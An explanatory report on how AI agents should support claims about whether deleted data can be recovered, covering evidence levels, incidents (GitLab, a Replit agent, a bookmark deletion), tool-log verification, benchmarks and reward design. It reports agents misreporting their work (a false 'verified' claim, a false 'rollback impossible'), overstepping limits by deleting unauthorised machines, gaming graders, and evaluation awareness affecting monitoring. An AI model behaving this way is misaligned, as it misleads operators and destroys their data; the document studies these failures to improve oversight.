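Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, state exactly when a failed search justifies a negative answer. They call the range of things a question asks about *S(q)* and the range the evidence covers *S(E)*. If the evidence contains no trace of the thing in question, the answer "no" is justified only when two conditions hold:

- The evidence is complete for everything in *S(E)*.
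- *S(q)* lies entirely within *S(E)*.

The right answer is "unknown" when a search could have missed what it was looking for. For example, suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. A complete index of the whole conference can justify a "no". The top 20 results of a keyword search cannot, and neither can a complete index of the main track, because the paper may have been in another track.

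Suppose an agent lists the snapshots in a customer's project and gets an empty list. If the list is complete, the agent can say that the project has no snapshots visible to its account. But the operator usually wants to know whether anyone can restore the data, and the provider may have its own copies, or a colleague may have exported the data last month. The agent can therefore seldom establish more than that it found no copy in the places it checked.

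An agent can make a stronger negative claim if it limits the claim to one place. Lyle, Guttman and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Investigation Techniques*, a review for the US standards institute NIST, explain that nobody can recover deleted data from a disk once new data has overwritten it. Evidence that a file was overwritten would therefore support the claim "this disk no longer holds the file", but would not show whether copies exist elsewhere.

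Language models often miss this distinction. Without special instructions, the three small models that Min and colleagues tested wrongly answered "no" to 37%, 41% and 76% of the questions where the evidence was incomplete. They did worst when only the type of source implied that something might be missing. An empty search result is similar, since it rarely lists the places the search left out. Explaining the rule and telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt reduced these errors, but Qwen3.5-9B then wrongly answered "unknown" to 31% of the questions with complete evidence, up from 22% without special instructions. An agent can avoid both errors by limiting its claim to the places it checked.

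An agent's search may be incomplete even in places it can access. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every matching document in collections of thousands of texts. Claude Opus 5.5 found 82% of them on average and GPT-6.1-Sol found 63%. The agents were much more accurate when given just 100 documents to classify, so the main difficulty was searching. Agents running in OpenAI's Codex harness rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half the collection.

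Lyle and colleagues warn that a keyword search with forensic software can miss a word in an encrypted or compressed file, or in text stored in an unexpected encoding. "I searched the disk" is therefore weak evidence unless the agent also reports how it searched.

### From general knowledge to a trial restore

A claim that data is safe is true if at least one good copy exists, but the evidence for that copy can range from a guess to a completed restoration.

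| Evidence, weakest first | What it leaves open | False safety claim it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of similar systems | Everything about this product and this customer | None |
| Product documentation | Whether the text is current and the feature applies to this customer | The product never makes such a copy, or stores it with the original |
| Configuration | Whether the backup has ever run successfully | Nobody turned the backup on for this data |
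| A listing of the copy | Its age and contents | The backup job produced nothing, or the deletion destroyed the copy too |
| The copy's date, size and integrity | Whether it contains the right data and will restore | The copy is out of date, empty or damaged |
| A trial restore | Whether the restored data is complete | The copy exists but nobody can restore it |

A 2017 outage at GitLab, which hosts software projects, illustrates most of these levels, though no AI agent was involved. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer trying to repair a standby database wiped the main one by mistake, removing about 300 GB before stopping the command. Most of the company's backup arrangements failed.

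Documentation can establish what a product is designed to keep. Replit lists database contents among the things every checkpoint preserves, so an agent that has read this knows to look for a checkpoint, but it still has to find out whether one exists from before the loss. Some features also depend on the customer's plan, as Replit's scheduled backups do. Documentation can also mislead, as Railway's did in the PocketOS case.

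Reading the configuration would have revealed one of the gaps in GitLab's backups. The company had enabled disk snapshots for its file servers but not for its database servers, because it assumed its other backups were sufficient.

A configuration check would not have exposed the failure of GitLab's database exports. GitLab had scheduled a daily export to online storage, but the export program was built for version 9.2 of the database software and the database ran version 9.6, so every export stopped with an error. The system emailed warnings, but the receiving mail server rejected them. Staff discovered the problem only when they looked in the storage area and found it empty.

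A file listing can also mislead if it gives only names. GitLab recorded in its notes from the night of the outage that the regular backups seemed to be "producing files only a few bytes in size". Someone who saw only the file names could have reported that backups existed.

Integrity checks often use a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. If the hash matches one recorded when the backup was made, the copy has almost certainly not changed since. A match doesn't show that the copy contains the lost data, because an unchanged copy of an empty file would also pass.

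GitLab had not regularly tested its backups because nobody was responsible for doing so. It restored its data from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier for load testing. GitLab's process for moving snapshots to its test environment had removed the webhooks, which are settings that notify other services of changes, so staff had to recover those separately. Changes made after the snapshot were lost permanently, affecting an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

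A trial restore can cover just part of the backup. NIST guidance reproduced in graphgrc's *NIST 800-53v5* suggests retrieving a random sample of backup files and comparing it with the original information. If a deletion has left no original, the agent has to compare the restored data with whatever survives, such as an earlier record count. It should restore to a separate location, since restoring over the live system could destroy newer data.

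Even strong evidence does not support a claim if it concerns a different system or version. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it came from an older version without the fix. Similarly, a flawless trial restore of a test database is not evidence that anyone can restore the live database.

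### The 474 bookmark files

*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* describes an agent that gathered web addresses from a folder of personal notes into a single table and deleted 474 of the original files. Git still held the deleted files, so they were recoverable. The writer made several sensible checks in July 2026, but they did not answer the separate and more important question of whether the table had preserved everything useful in those files.

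The agent's report was thorough, but the owner also checked it himself. He counted the deletions in Git, opened four files the agent had said it was keeping, and compared about eight of the table's 723 rows with the original notes. Everything matched, and he concluded that the deletions were correct.

Later that night, a separately written program found 196 missing addresses. The first conversion had taken only the first address from each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. The rows the owner had checked all came from notes with a single address, where the faulty method worked, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed the error.

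He had also sampled rows from the table instead of the original notes. A missing address has no row, so sampling rows can't find it. If the first conversion made one row per note, about an eighth of the notes contained extra addresses, and a random sample of eight original notes would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. Even that sample could have missed them all, so a claim that nothing is missing requires a comparison with the whole source.

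Even matching totals would not be enough to show that everything was recovered. The owner built a small exercise with five fictional notes. One faulty output has the right number of rows, addresses and retained notes but is missing a sentence about which entrance to use in the rain. Only comparing the contents reveals the error. Similarly, he acknowledges that recovering the 196 addresses didn't establish that every useful idea in the notes had survived.

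The agent's false safety claim did little harm because Git kept the originals. If the owner had cleared the Git history after his checks passed, he would probably have lost the missing addresses, and he would have had no reason to look for them.

### What a well-formed claim contains

A recovery claim that a reader can check states five things:

- what data it concerns
- which places the agent checked
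- what it found there
- when it checked
- what remains unknown

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends something similar for software work. In one of its cases, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the real plugin then hung. The paper's rewritten report still includes the successful test, but states that the client was simulated and that startup in the real program still needs checking.

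The Replit agent's statement that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all database versions contained almost none of this. Suppose the agent had queried the live database after its command and checked nothing else. It could then have written:

> The live tables of executives and companies were empty when I queried them on 18 July, after running `npm run db:push`. I have checked only the live database. I have not read Replit's guide to rollbacks or looked for a checkpoint from before the command, and I do not know whether Replit keeps other copies. I recommend looking for a checkpoint before you change anything else.

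This version would have directed Lemkin to the feature that worked. If the agent had also read the guide that The Stack quotes, it could have added that a rollback should reverse database changes, though it had not tested one.

Asking for this form doesn't guarantee that the contents are accurate. Min and colleagues had models state the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence before answering. Compared with explaining the rule, this reduced Qwen3.5-9B's rate of unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 20%, but raised Gemma-4-12B's from 45% to 56%. The earliest mistake was most often in the description of what the evidence covered, but a reader can see and correct that description, which a bare "it is impossible" leaves out.

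### Comparing the claim with the tool log

The harness's log of tool calls lets a reader test the claim without trusting the agent. For the statement "I listed the backups and found none", the reader would ask:

1. Did the agent make such a call?
2. Did the call concern the right account, database and dates?
3. Did it return a complete result, or an error or partial list?
4. Did it run after the deletion? An earlier listing cannot show that a copy survived.
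5. Does the conclusion go beyond the places the call covered?

A program can do much of this checking. According to *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), software can mechanically check, among other things, whether a tool call was made, the order of events and the final state of the system. If the Replit agent's log contained no call that looked for earlier database versions, a program could flag the claim "all versions destroyed" as unsupported without knowing whether a rollback would work.

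*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the harness issue a signed receipt for each tool call. The receipt records details such as the tool used and the number of results, and the model can't forge receipts because it lacks access to the signing key. When an agent reports that it found nothing, a program checks whether the receipt shows zero results. In a benchmark of constructed responses, the system caught 91.3% of false claims that nothing had been found, and its checks took less than 15 milliseconds per response.

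The receipts can show whether a claim matches the tool's output, but not whether the call covered the right places. If an agent lists backups in the wrong account and gets none, the receipt correctly shows zero, and the claim "no backups exist" passes the check. Catching that error requires comparing the scope of the claim with the scope of the call, as Min and colleagues' condition requires.

FaithDetector, the tool described in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, uses another language model, GPT-6 Astra, to compare each claim in an agent's report with the log. It found 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, compared with 60% when the same model was simply asked to look for such claims. About 9% of the claims FaithDetector flagged were false positives. It may miss errors that depend on facts outside the log, such as a second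 account the agent never opened.

### Claims made in an emergency

A trial restore may take too long to wait for during an outage. GitLab needed about 18 hours just to copy its surviving data to the live server, and had once spent more than a week restoring a single disk snapshot. If an agent had to complete a trial restore before saying anything, the operator would have to make the most urgent decisions without any information from it.

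Those decisions don't all need the same evidence. An operator who is told "I don't know yet" can still stop writing to a disk or contact a provider, because neither step destroys anything. Deleting a leftover copy does, which justifies waiting for a trial restore. The owner of the bookmark files likewise recommends matching the depth of a check to the effort it takes and the consequences of being wrong.

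An agent can make a provisional claim at once and update it as evidence comes in. GitLab's staff did this in their notes, without having to present a guess as a finding. They first wrote that they had not yet worked out where the regular backups were stored, that the backups did not appear to be working, and that a version mismatch might be the cause. The postmortem later confirmed the mismatch and explained why nobody had seen the warnings.

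For an invented database deletion at 14:00, an agent's messages might read:

- 14:02: "The orders table is empty. I have not looked for copies yet. Please pause new orders and do not reset the project."
- 14:06: "The project's backup list shows one copy, made at 02:00 today, of 4.1 GB. I have not tested it. It cannot include orders placed after 02:00. Nobody has asked the provider about later copies."
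- 15:10: "This replaces my 14:06 message. I restored the 02:00 copy to a separate database, and it contains 48,200 orders, the same number as last night's sales report. Orders placed after 02:00 are still missing. The provider has not replied."

The first message takes seconds to write and is enough to protect the data. By the second message, the operator knows which orders are at risk and can call the provider while the agent tests the copy.

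The third message identifies the one it replaces because an outdated claim can remain in other records. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that miscounted a project's outstanding tasks. The agent corrected itself when the user objected, but it also had to correct the project's status file. If an incident log still says "no backups" after the agent has found one, a colleague starting the next shift may wipe the disk that holds the backup.

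## How accurately agents report, and how their recovery claims could be tested

A tool log can show whether an agent ran a check to support a particular recovery claim. Judging how far to trust an agent in general would require comparing many such claims with what could actually be restored. No published benchmark appears to do this. The closest ones assess how reversible an action is before it happens, look for deleted information that has survived, or measure how honestly models report other kinds of work.

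### Benchmarks that come close

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' tool actions into five classes by what someone could restore or compensate for afterwards. The classification covers only recovery methods available to whoever is acting, so it presumably excludes copies that only a provider can reach. The paper's controlled recovery studies also showed that simple undo procedures have limits. Even restoring a saved copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work.

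*POLAR* (2026) describes a system for preventing risky tool calls that scores each action's reversibility from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse receives a preset weight, *w*. An action that can only be compensated for receives *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* is a weight for the kind of loss that remains, so *w* = 1 and *l* = 0.3 give a score of 0.7. An action that is reversible only within some limit keeps its full weight while the limit holds and scores 0 afterwards, much as a deletion becomes irreversible when its retention window closes. The paper compares POLAR with a language model that must answer "REVERSIBLE" or "IRREVERSIBLE" in one word, so the model can't abstain.

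Both papers assess a call before the agent makes it. An agent could classify every call correctly and still tell the operator afterwards that a backup exists when the backup job has failed.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examines what agents tell users after acting. In one set of runs, Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation even though another record also matched the request. Its final message mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs where it acted, but by then the user could no longer choose between the two records. This figure measures how often the agent told the user a relevant fact, but not whether it was right about what could be restored.

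Benchmarks of agents' memory begin with a deletion and treat recovery of the deleted data as a privacy failure. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) exposed agents to invented secrets, deleted the original memory records and tried to get the secrets back. A single query recovered the secret about two thirds of the time with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and never with a matched agent that had not seen it. In another test, only separately stored pieces of each secret and a public rule for combining them remained. Models reconstructed the exact secret in 62% to 99% of cases.

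*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) similarly tests whether memory systems carry out deletion requests. Both benchmarks score whether deleted information is recovered, not whether the agent correctly says it can be.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, classified 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions and other records between sessions. They found more work on accumulating and retrieving these records than on governing or recovering them, and they call rollback "the rarest capability". They describe their collection as a map of a chosen area, not a complete census. They also focus mainly on repairing the agent's own records and the decisions based on them, which is a different task from restoring an operator's database.

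### What OpenAI measured before releasing GPT-5.6

Some of the most useful figures on honest reporting come from system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI estimated how the new model would behave by having it answer real requests before release.

OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It removed the last reply in each conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, write another. An automatic grader then labelled the replies for faults such as misrepresenting whether work was complete. OpenAI repeated the process with GPT-5.5 and compared how often the two models' simulated replies had these faults.

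GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work roughly 30% less often than GPT-5.5, and concealed its uncertainty 10% less often. These are relative changes, so a fall from 1,000 to 700 cases per 100,000 replies and a fall from 10 to 7 would both count as 30%.

OpenAI also checked the simulation's accuracy by comparing simulated GPT-5.5 replies with real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which would make a fault that really occurred 100 times appear about 67 or 150 times in the simulation. Comparing two simulations removes errors that affect both models equally, but an error that affects only one could still account for much of a 30% difference. OpenAI also used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and did not correct for testing many kinds of fault at once, so some of the apparent changes may be due to chance.

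Simulating a coding agent is harder, because its commands change files and services. OpenAI had both models continue from the same partial records of its staff's coding sessions, while another model imitated the tools' responses. The imitating model could draw on the state of the code at the time and on a store of real tool calls and their results. In head-to-head comparisons, a grader picked the simulated session as the real one 42% of the time. Guessing at random would have given about 50%.

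In these coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took severe unrequested actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI defines actions at this severity level as ones that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company, though it says the absolute rates remain low. It suspects the increase is partly due to the model's greater persistence, which instructions to keep going can reinforce.

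The ChatGPT figures are therefore a poor guide to how the same model behaves as an agent. OpenAI's severity scale can also understate the harm a recovery claim can do. It lists overstating confidence and overclaiming success as examples of low-severity faults, but an exaggerated claim about a backup can lead an operator to delete the last good copy.

A separate test measured whether models could finish a coding task without overwriting changes that the testers had planted in the workspace:

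| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote protected work in 17% of tasks and GPT-5.5 in 12%, if the scores are shares of tasks. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, which may explain part of the difference. The scores do not measure what a model tells the user about the work it has overwritten.

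The card also gives a reason to score an agent's final message separately from its reasoning. OpenAI tested whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour using only a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Some tasks had unreliable tools or no possible solution. In cases the monitor missed, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its tools were unavailable, but often treated the failure as temporary or planned to disclose it. Its final answer could still present unverified work as completed. An agent could note in its reasoning that its backup listing had failed and then tell the operator that the backups were fine.

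### A false "verified" and an honest "may have been lost"

OpenAI's card includes its monitor's summaries of misbehaviour in real sessions at the company. In one session, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to describe an equation as computed and verified, although it knew this was false. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script had assigned the expected answer instead of computing it from the integral.

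Because the monitor could read the model's reasoning, OpenAI had better evidence of a deliberate falsehood than anyone has published about the Replit agent's rollback claim. Someone reading only the draft could not tell from the word "verified" whether anyone had checked. An agent could just as easily call a backup "verified" without checking it.

In another session, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped their active processes and forcibly removed Git working folders. It later acknowledged that work on one machine that had not been committed to Git might have been lost. It stopped after the user objected.

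The model behaved recklessly in the second session, but its report of the damage was more accurate than its claim about the equation. Git had no record of the uncommitted changes, so they were probably lost, but somebody might have had a snapshot of the machine, and the model allowed for that by writing "may have been lost". A test that combined behavior and reporting into one score would hide that an agent can report honestly after destroying data, or mislead without doing any damage.

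OpenAI's later results do not settle whether its agents' reports have improved. OpenAI's August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that the new ChatGPT version of GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower rates of factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. However, the coding agent Codex kept the July models. In its card for the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. That result covers the model's actions in browsing and workplace settings, not what it says after data has been lost.

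### Anthropic's tests of honesty

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking. Their system card (June 2026) includes a test of whether the model's summaries of coding work are honest. According to Digital Applied (2026), 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

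That is a large improvement on a task similar to writing the reports agents usually give. But a model summarising its code can see the code and the test results, while a model judging whether data can be recovered often can't see the provider's backups.

Evidence from real use of Mythos 5 inside Anthropic is less reassuring. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card's review of 886 sessions, which found six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. An unsupported recovery claim combines both faults. Anthropic also says in the card that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

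An earlier Anthropic test comes close to measuring invented checks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an account of the Claude Mythos Preview card from April 2026, describes 500 prompts that require tools the model does not have, such as tools for reading files or querying a database. Another 500 refer to missing attachments or other missing material. The honest response is to say that the file cannot be seen or the query cannot be run. If these prompts included a request to list a customer's backups, they would test one common route to a false recovery claim in agents without the right tool, but they would not catch an agent that has the tool and misreads an empty result.

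Anthropic measures honesty under pressure with MASK, the benchmark that compares a model's answers with and without pressure. In the April results, Mythos Preview was honest 95.4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 90.3% and Sonnet 4.6 89.1%. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the new model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low. A hosting company's support agent instructed to reassure customers might therefore falsely tell them that their data is safe, though nobody has published a test of that situation.

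The same model is less likely than its predecessors, including Claude Opus 5, to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. A single honesty ranking would hide this difference. Both results matter for recovery claims, because an agent may be truthful about its own work and still repeat an employer's false assurance.

Anthropic also tested whether the model answers factual questions when it should abstain. Without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, models that behave very differently can score nearly the same. For example, a model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions would score 50, while one with 70 right, 21 wrong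 and 9 abstentions would score 49. The first model would be much better for an operator who might delete a copy because of a wrong answer.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's finding that the model is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", meaning its confidence in how new an idea is doesn't match the facts. The finding comes from a research exercise, so it is only indirect evidence about the model's confidence in a backup.

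Anthropic's Mythos Preview card lists tests of destructive actions separately from tests of honesty. A test of recovery claims would have to combine them by causing a deletion and then checking what the agent says about it.

### A test with known answers

The results of the test described here are invented. The testers would build 200 small systems with databases, files and backups, then delete data from each. They would leave a usable copy in 100 of the systems and confirm that it works by restoring it before the agent's run. In the other 100, they would make sure that no copy survived. They should run the simulated hosting service themselves, because they could not rule out hidden backups on a commercial platform like Railway.

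The testers also have to define "recoverable" for each case. For example, it could mean that the operator or the provider can restore the whole orders table within 24 hours, using any method the service offers.

The test cases should come in pairs that look identical at first and differ only in whether a copy of the lost data survived. Saleh and colleagues similarly matched agents that had seen a secret with agents that had not. In most pairs, the agent should be able to discover the difference, for example by listing snapshots or asking a support desk. In a few pairs, it should have no way to find out, so that "unknown" is the only justified answer.

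Some cases should reproduce mistakes from real incidents:

- The agent's login cannot see the backups, so the list comes back empty.
- The manual describes an older version of the product.
- A backup file exists but is only a few bytes long.
- The deletion removed the visible snapshots, but the provider still has another copy.

After each deletion, the tester would ask the agent neutrally whether the data can be restored. Separate runs could open with an accusation, as in CAVE-Bench, to test whether pressure changes the answer. The agent should be free to answer in its own words, since having to choose between "recoverable" and "gone" would prevent it from abstaining.

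Someone then has to classify those answers. Saleh and colleagues found that a scoring program could count a reply containing the right answer as a failure if the program didn't match the requested format, so testers should have people check a sample of the classifications. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* describes a similar check on another task, in which the researchers' program agreed with a model's reading of 49 out of 50 answers.

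### Working out the error rates

Suppose the agent gives these answers:

| True state of the data | "Recoverable" | "Gone" | "Unknown" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 65 | 20 | 15 | 100 |
| Not recoverable | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |

The agent makes a false loss claim in 20 of the 100 recoverable cases and a false safety claim in 10 of the 100 unrecoverable cases. It gives 175 definite answers, of which 145 (65 + 80), or 83%, are correct.

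That 83% depends on the even split between recoverable and unrecoverable cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 real losses were recoverable and the agent's error rates stayed the same. It would say "gone" in 180 recoverable cases and 80 unrecoverable ones. The accuracy of its definite claims would fall only to 78%, but 69% of its "gone" claims would be false, up from 20% in the test. The two error rates are more useful than overall accuracy because an operator can combine them with an estimate of how many real losses are recoverable.

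The testers should also report how often the agent abstains, which here is 25 times in 200, or 12.5%, because an agent that always answered "unknown" would make no false claims but would be of little help. To separate justified abstentions from avoidable ones, the testers could check whether the agent had a tool that would have settled the question and didn't use it.

Even 100 cases of each kind leave considerable uncertainty. A measured false loss rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 29%, and a measured false safety rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 17%. Running the same few cases many times would narrow these ranges less than it appears to, because an agent may repeat the same mistake in every run of a case.

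### Right answers without a check

An agent can also score well by guessing. Suppose the tool logs contain no relevant check for 60 of the 145 correct claims. Then 41% of the correct claims (60 ÷ 145) are unsupported. The agent's accuracy is 83% (145 ÷ 175), but only 49% of its definite claims (85 ÷ 175) are both correct and supported.

Unsupported claims matter even when they are true. An agent that assumes every hosted database has a nightly backup will be right until it works for a customer who never turned backups on. Its accuracy would then fall because the new customers' systems differ from those in the test, even though the agent itself has not changed.

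Testers can use the paired cases to decide whether a check supports a claim, by comparing its result when the copy survives with its result when it doesn't. If listing snapshots returns different results in the two cases, the call can support a claim. If it returns the same empty list in both because the agent lacks permission, it supports neither answer, though a claim based on it could still be correct in one case by luck.

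The testers should also sort the 30 wrong claims into honest errors, such as trusting a full-sized backup that turns out to be damaged, and claims the agent made without running any relevant check. An operator could reduce honest errors by providing better tools, but they would not help much if the agent did not call them.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and answer more carefully than it would at work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's tests for this problem in Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked its sense that it was being tested to a specific choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour,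 or even in which direction.

Operators could avoid part of this problem by running the test as an unannounced drill. During ordinary work, they would delete some data that they had already copied elsewhere, ask the agent whether it was recoverable, and then try to restore it to check the answer. The drill would also show whether their backups worked.

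## Training agents to claim only what they have evidence for

Developers could use a test with known answers to train agents as well as grade them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whether an agent learns to look for a backup or to guess therefore depends on how the grader scores guesses. Nobody appears to have published such training for recovery claims, so the argument for it relies on calculating which behaviour would earn more reward and on training for similar problems.

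### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under this kind of grading, "I don't know" is never the best answer, however unsure the model is, because a guess may gain a point and cannot lose one.

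Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which checks whether a coding agent's fix passes a project's tests. An agent that admits it could not find a fix gets the same score there as one that submits a broken fix and calls it finished.

For some facts, a model can do little except guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. A particular customer's backups normally don't appear in the training data at all, so the agent has to look for them. If the search is inconclusive, grading that only marks answers right or wrong still rewards guessing over abstaining.

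### Making wrong claims cost something

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct claim, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for a wrong claim. If a claim has probability *p* of being correct, its average score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*. That is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

With no penalty (*L* = 0), any chance of being right makes a claim worthwhile. With *L* = 1, the agent should make a claim only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with *L* = 9, only if it is more than 90% likely.

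Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question the confidence threshold, *t*, above which the model should answer. The matching penalty for a wrong answer is *t* / (1 − *t*). A single model can then adapt to each threshold, whereas if the threshold is unstated, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a model that answers more readily does better under others.

Recovery claims need this flexibility because the decisions based on them require very different levels of reliability. In the earlier example with $50,000 of data, deleting a leftover copy to save $500 made sense only if the claim that another copy existed was more than 99% reliable, which corresponds to *L* = 99. An operator deciding whether to phone the provider could act on a much less reliable claim. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties should ideally reflect the harm an error does, but consider this impractical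 because the harm depends on the application and the users.

### When checking beats guessing

An agent can often do something an exam candidate can't, which is to look up the answer. Suppose it can run a conclusive check, such as a trial restore, at a cost of *c* points for the time and computing involved. It then makes a correct claim and scores 1 − *c*. Checking beats guessing when

1 − *c* > *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

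which simplifies to

*c* < (1 + *L*) × (1 − *p*)

Checking is therefore worth more when errors carry a bigger penalty or the agent is less sure. If 95% of similar databases have a working backup and a check costs 0.1, the average scores are:

| Penalty for a wrong claim | Guess "there is a backup" | Check, then claim | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0 | **0.95** | 0.90 | 0 |
| *L* = 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
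| *L* = 9 | 0.50 | **0.90** | 0 |

Training favours the guess when there is no penalty and the check when there is any penalty above 1, because it reinforces whichever behaviour scores better on average. The agent doesn't have to work out which one that is.

The penalty doesn't help when no check is available. At *L* = 9, guessing still scores 0.50 on average and abstaining scores 0, so training teaches the agent to assert that a backup exists because most customers have one. Raising *L* above 19 would make abstaining better in this example, but if 99% of customers had backups, *L* would have to exceed 99. A penalty that large would also discourage claims based on good but imperfect evidence, such as a recent backup of the right size that nobody has restored.

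Rewarding accuracy alone therefore can't ensure that an agent has evidence, and can even train it to make unsupported claims.

### Paying for the evidence

One remedy is to give half the training systems a surviving copy, with nothing visible at the start to distinguish them from the rest, so that guessing from the base rate is right only half the time. Checking then scores higher on average than guessing, even with no penalty for errors, provided the deduction for checking is less than 0.5. If no check is available and the error penalty *L* is 9, guessing averages −4, so the agent learns to abstain.

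Each simulated hosting company should also appear with backups on and off, and with manuals that describe different versions of its product. If every customer of one company had backups, the agent could learn to associate the company's name with the answer. The grader needs the correct answer about whether the data can be restored, but the agent must not be able to read it anywhere.

The other remedy is to compare the claim with the tool log. The grader could subtract a further penalty, *U*, for any definite claim made without a relevant check, even if the claim is true. A correct claim earns at most 1, so if *U* is greater than 1, an unsupported claim can never score higher than abstaining. An agent that checks first still scores 0.90.

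An agent could avoid this penalty by making the call and ignoring the result. In the example with a 95% base rate and *L* = 9, guessing after an ignored check scores 0.40, which is still better than abstaining. This behavior is plausible because some agents Mao and colleagues tested cited the evidence for keeping a piece of work and then damaged it anyway.

Paired systems discourage agents from running a check and ignoring its result. The two systems look the same until the agent lists the backups, but the data can be recovered in only one of them, so an agent that ignores the list will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. The grader can also require a check whose result depends on whether the copy survived, as in the test with known answers. Otherwise an agent could satisfy the grader by listing the backups of an unrelated project.

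The training also needs tools that fail without reporting an error. In the experiments by Sethi and colleagues, the main model was honest whenever the tool reported an error, so training only on error messages would mostly reward honesty the model already showed. When the tool reported success but returned out-of-date or unavailable information, 18.6% of the answers were dishonest. A training task could reproduce this kind of failure by returning last month's list of snapshots with a success message.

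Ordinary computer faults would also be useful in training. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that whether an agent invents a result depends on the specific fault. Its examples are a permission error from the operating system, a truncated query result and a locked database, any of which could also keep an agent from finding a backup.

### Rewarding an accurate level of confidence

Another approach is to reward the model for accurately stating how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence, *q*, between 0 and 1. A correct answer scored 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scored −*q*². A wrong answer therefore scored about −0.90 if given with 95% confidence and −0.25 if given with 50% confidence.

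Damani and colleagues prove that the model scores best on average when it chooses the answer most likely to be right and reports that answer's true chance of being right. They also show that some other scoring rules do not guarantee this. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, a model that reported 50% confidence in its best answer would average about −0.19, but it could score 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting no confidence in it.

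The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

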